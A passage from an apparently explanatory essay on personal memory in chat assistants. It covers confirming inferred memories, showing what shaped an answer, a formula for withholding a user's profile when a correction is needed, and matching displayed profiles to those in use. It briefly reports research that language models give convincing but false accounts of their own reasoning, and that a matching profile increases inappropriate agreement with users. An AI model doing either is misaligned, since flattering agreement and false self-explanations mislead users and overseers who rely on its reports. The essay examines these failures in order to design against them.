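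Too many questions would tire users. In the worked example of Horvitz's method above, asking beats the next-best choice by at most about 0.14. If irritation from repeated questions lowers the value of asking by more than that, asking is never the best choice, and the assistant should do nothing below a probability of 0.625 and act above it. Tired users may also accept everything, as some of MICA's users did, which makes it look as if they consented to a wrong inference.

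How much work it takes for users to confirm what a system saves about them depends on what it stores. In Dash and colleagues' study, the average ChatGPT user with saved memories would have had to answer about 32 questions over their whole history to confirm every memory. A profile that software rewrites in the background would require far more. A reasonable compromise is for the system to save a preference for short answers without asking, since the user can easily see and reverse its effects, but to ask before saving health information or a political view.

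The wording of the question also matters. If the assistant asks "Do you support rent control?", the user can say yes without indicating what the assistant should do with that answer. Asking "Are you for rent control, or preparing to argue about it, and should I remember either?" lets the user supply the purpose too. For preferences about how the assistant answers, it can have users compare two answers, as the calibration interface tested by Bo and colleagues did.

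### Showing what shaped an answer

A user confirms a memory once, but it may then affect hundreds of answers, so some assistants try to show which personal information they used. Most of the evidence on whether such explanations help comes from older software. MICA could explain why it had made its suggestions, but in one study none of its users opened the explanation. Most said they were too busy with the task or didn't need it, and the researchers had not shown them what it contained. *Understanding the Utility of Rationale in a Mixed-Initiative System for GUI Customization* later compared MICA with and without the explanations. Many users wanted them, and they increased trust and made the system more understandable and predictable, but other users didn't want or need them.

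A chatbot should not explain an answer by asking the model why it gave it. Chen and colleagues point to research showing that language models often give convincing but false accounts of their own reasoning. The software can instead record which memories it placed in the model's context. That record accurately shows which memories the model received, but not which ones changed the answer.

An unpersonalized answer to the same question gives better evidence of the profile's effect. If the objections to rent control appear only in the version without the profile, the profile probably removed them, though the user would need to repeat the comparison to be sure. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who saw both versions chose the unpersonalized answer about as often as the personalized one, so the option is useful even to those who don't suspect bias. Users of Gemini and ChatGPT have to request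 an unpersonalized answer themselves. An assistant could offer one unprompted now and then, or whenever a stored opinion bears on the question. This would take extra computing and reading time, which is a reason to do it selectively.

### Withholding the profile

Software could also withhold the profile from the model when a question calls for correction. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a matching profile increased inappropriate agreement, which indirectly supports this approach. Withholding the profile should prevent that increase, but not the inappropriate agreement that models showed without one.

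Filters like those tested on OP-Bench withhold irrelevant memories, but they don't stop relevant ones from biasing an answer. If a user who supports rent control asks whether it works, that support is highly relevant, so a relevance filter would let it through where it is most likely to bias the answer.

A filter for correction would have to estimate the probability c that the user needs to hear something unwelcome. If the profile improves an ordinary answer by g and worsens a needed correction by h, the software should withhold it when

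c > g ÷ (g + h)

With g at 0.1 and h at 0.4, the threshold is 0.2, so the software should withhold the profile even when a correction is fairly unlikely. But some corrections depend on personal facts. An assistant can't tell a tenant that they have misread the local law without knowing where they live, or warn someone about a drug without knowing what else they take. It would be safer to withhold the user's opinions and identities but keep their style settings and any facts that bear on the answer. Users should also be able to see when the software has done this, or they may mistake the sudden loss of familiarity for a fault.

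### Does the profile on the screen match the one in use?

All these controls depend on users being able to see and edit the information that determines the answer. ChatGPT's memory summary, for example, may omit details that the system still uses, so correcting the summary may leave part of an inference in place.

Reading the model's activations directly reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Chen and colleagues' dashboard used one set of probes to display its estimates of the user and another to change the model's behaviour, because the probes that read an attribute best were not the best at controlling it. For gender, steering with the control probes produced the intended difference in 93 per cent of test questions, compared with 80 per cent for the reading probes. The display was still informative when it was wrong about the user. It classed one man as female while the model was suggesting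 dresses to him, so it correctly showed how the model was treating him.

For a profile made of text, a simpler remedy is to give the model exactly the text that the user can read and edit, and no other personal information. The software would still infer what goes in the profile, but a sentence the user deleted would no longer affect the next answer unless the software inferred it again from old chats. This approach loses some accuracy, because a profile short enough for people to check leaves out details that a longer one would keep.
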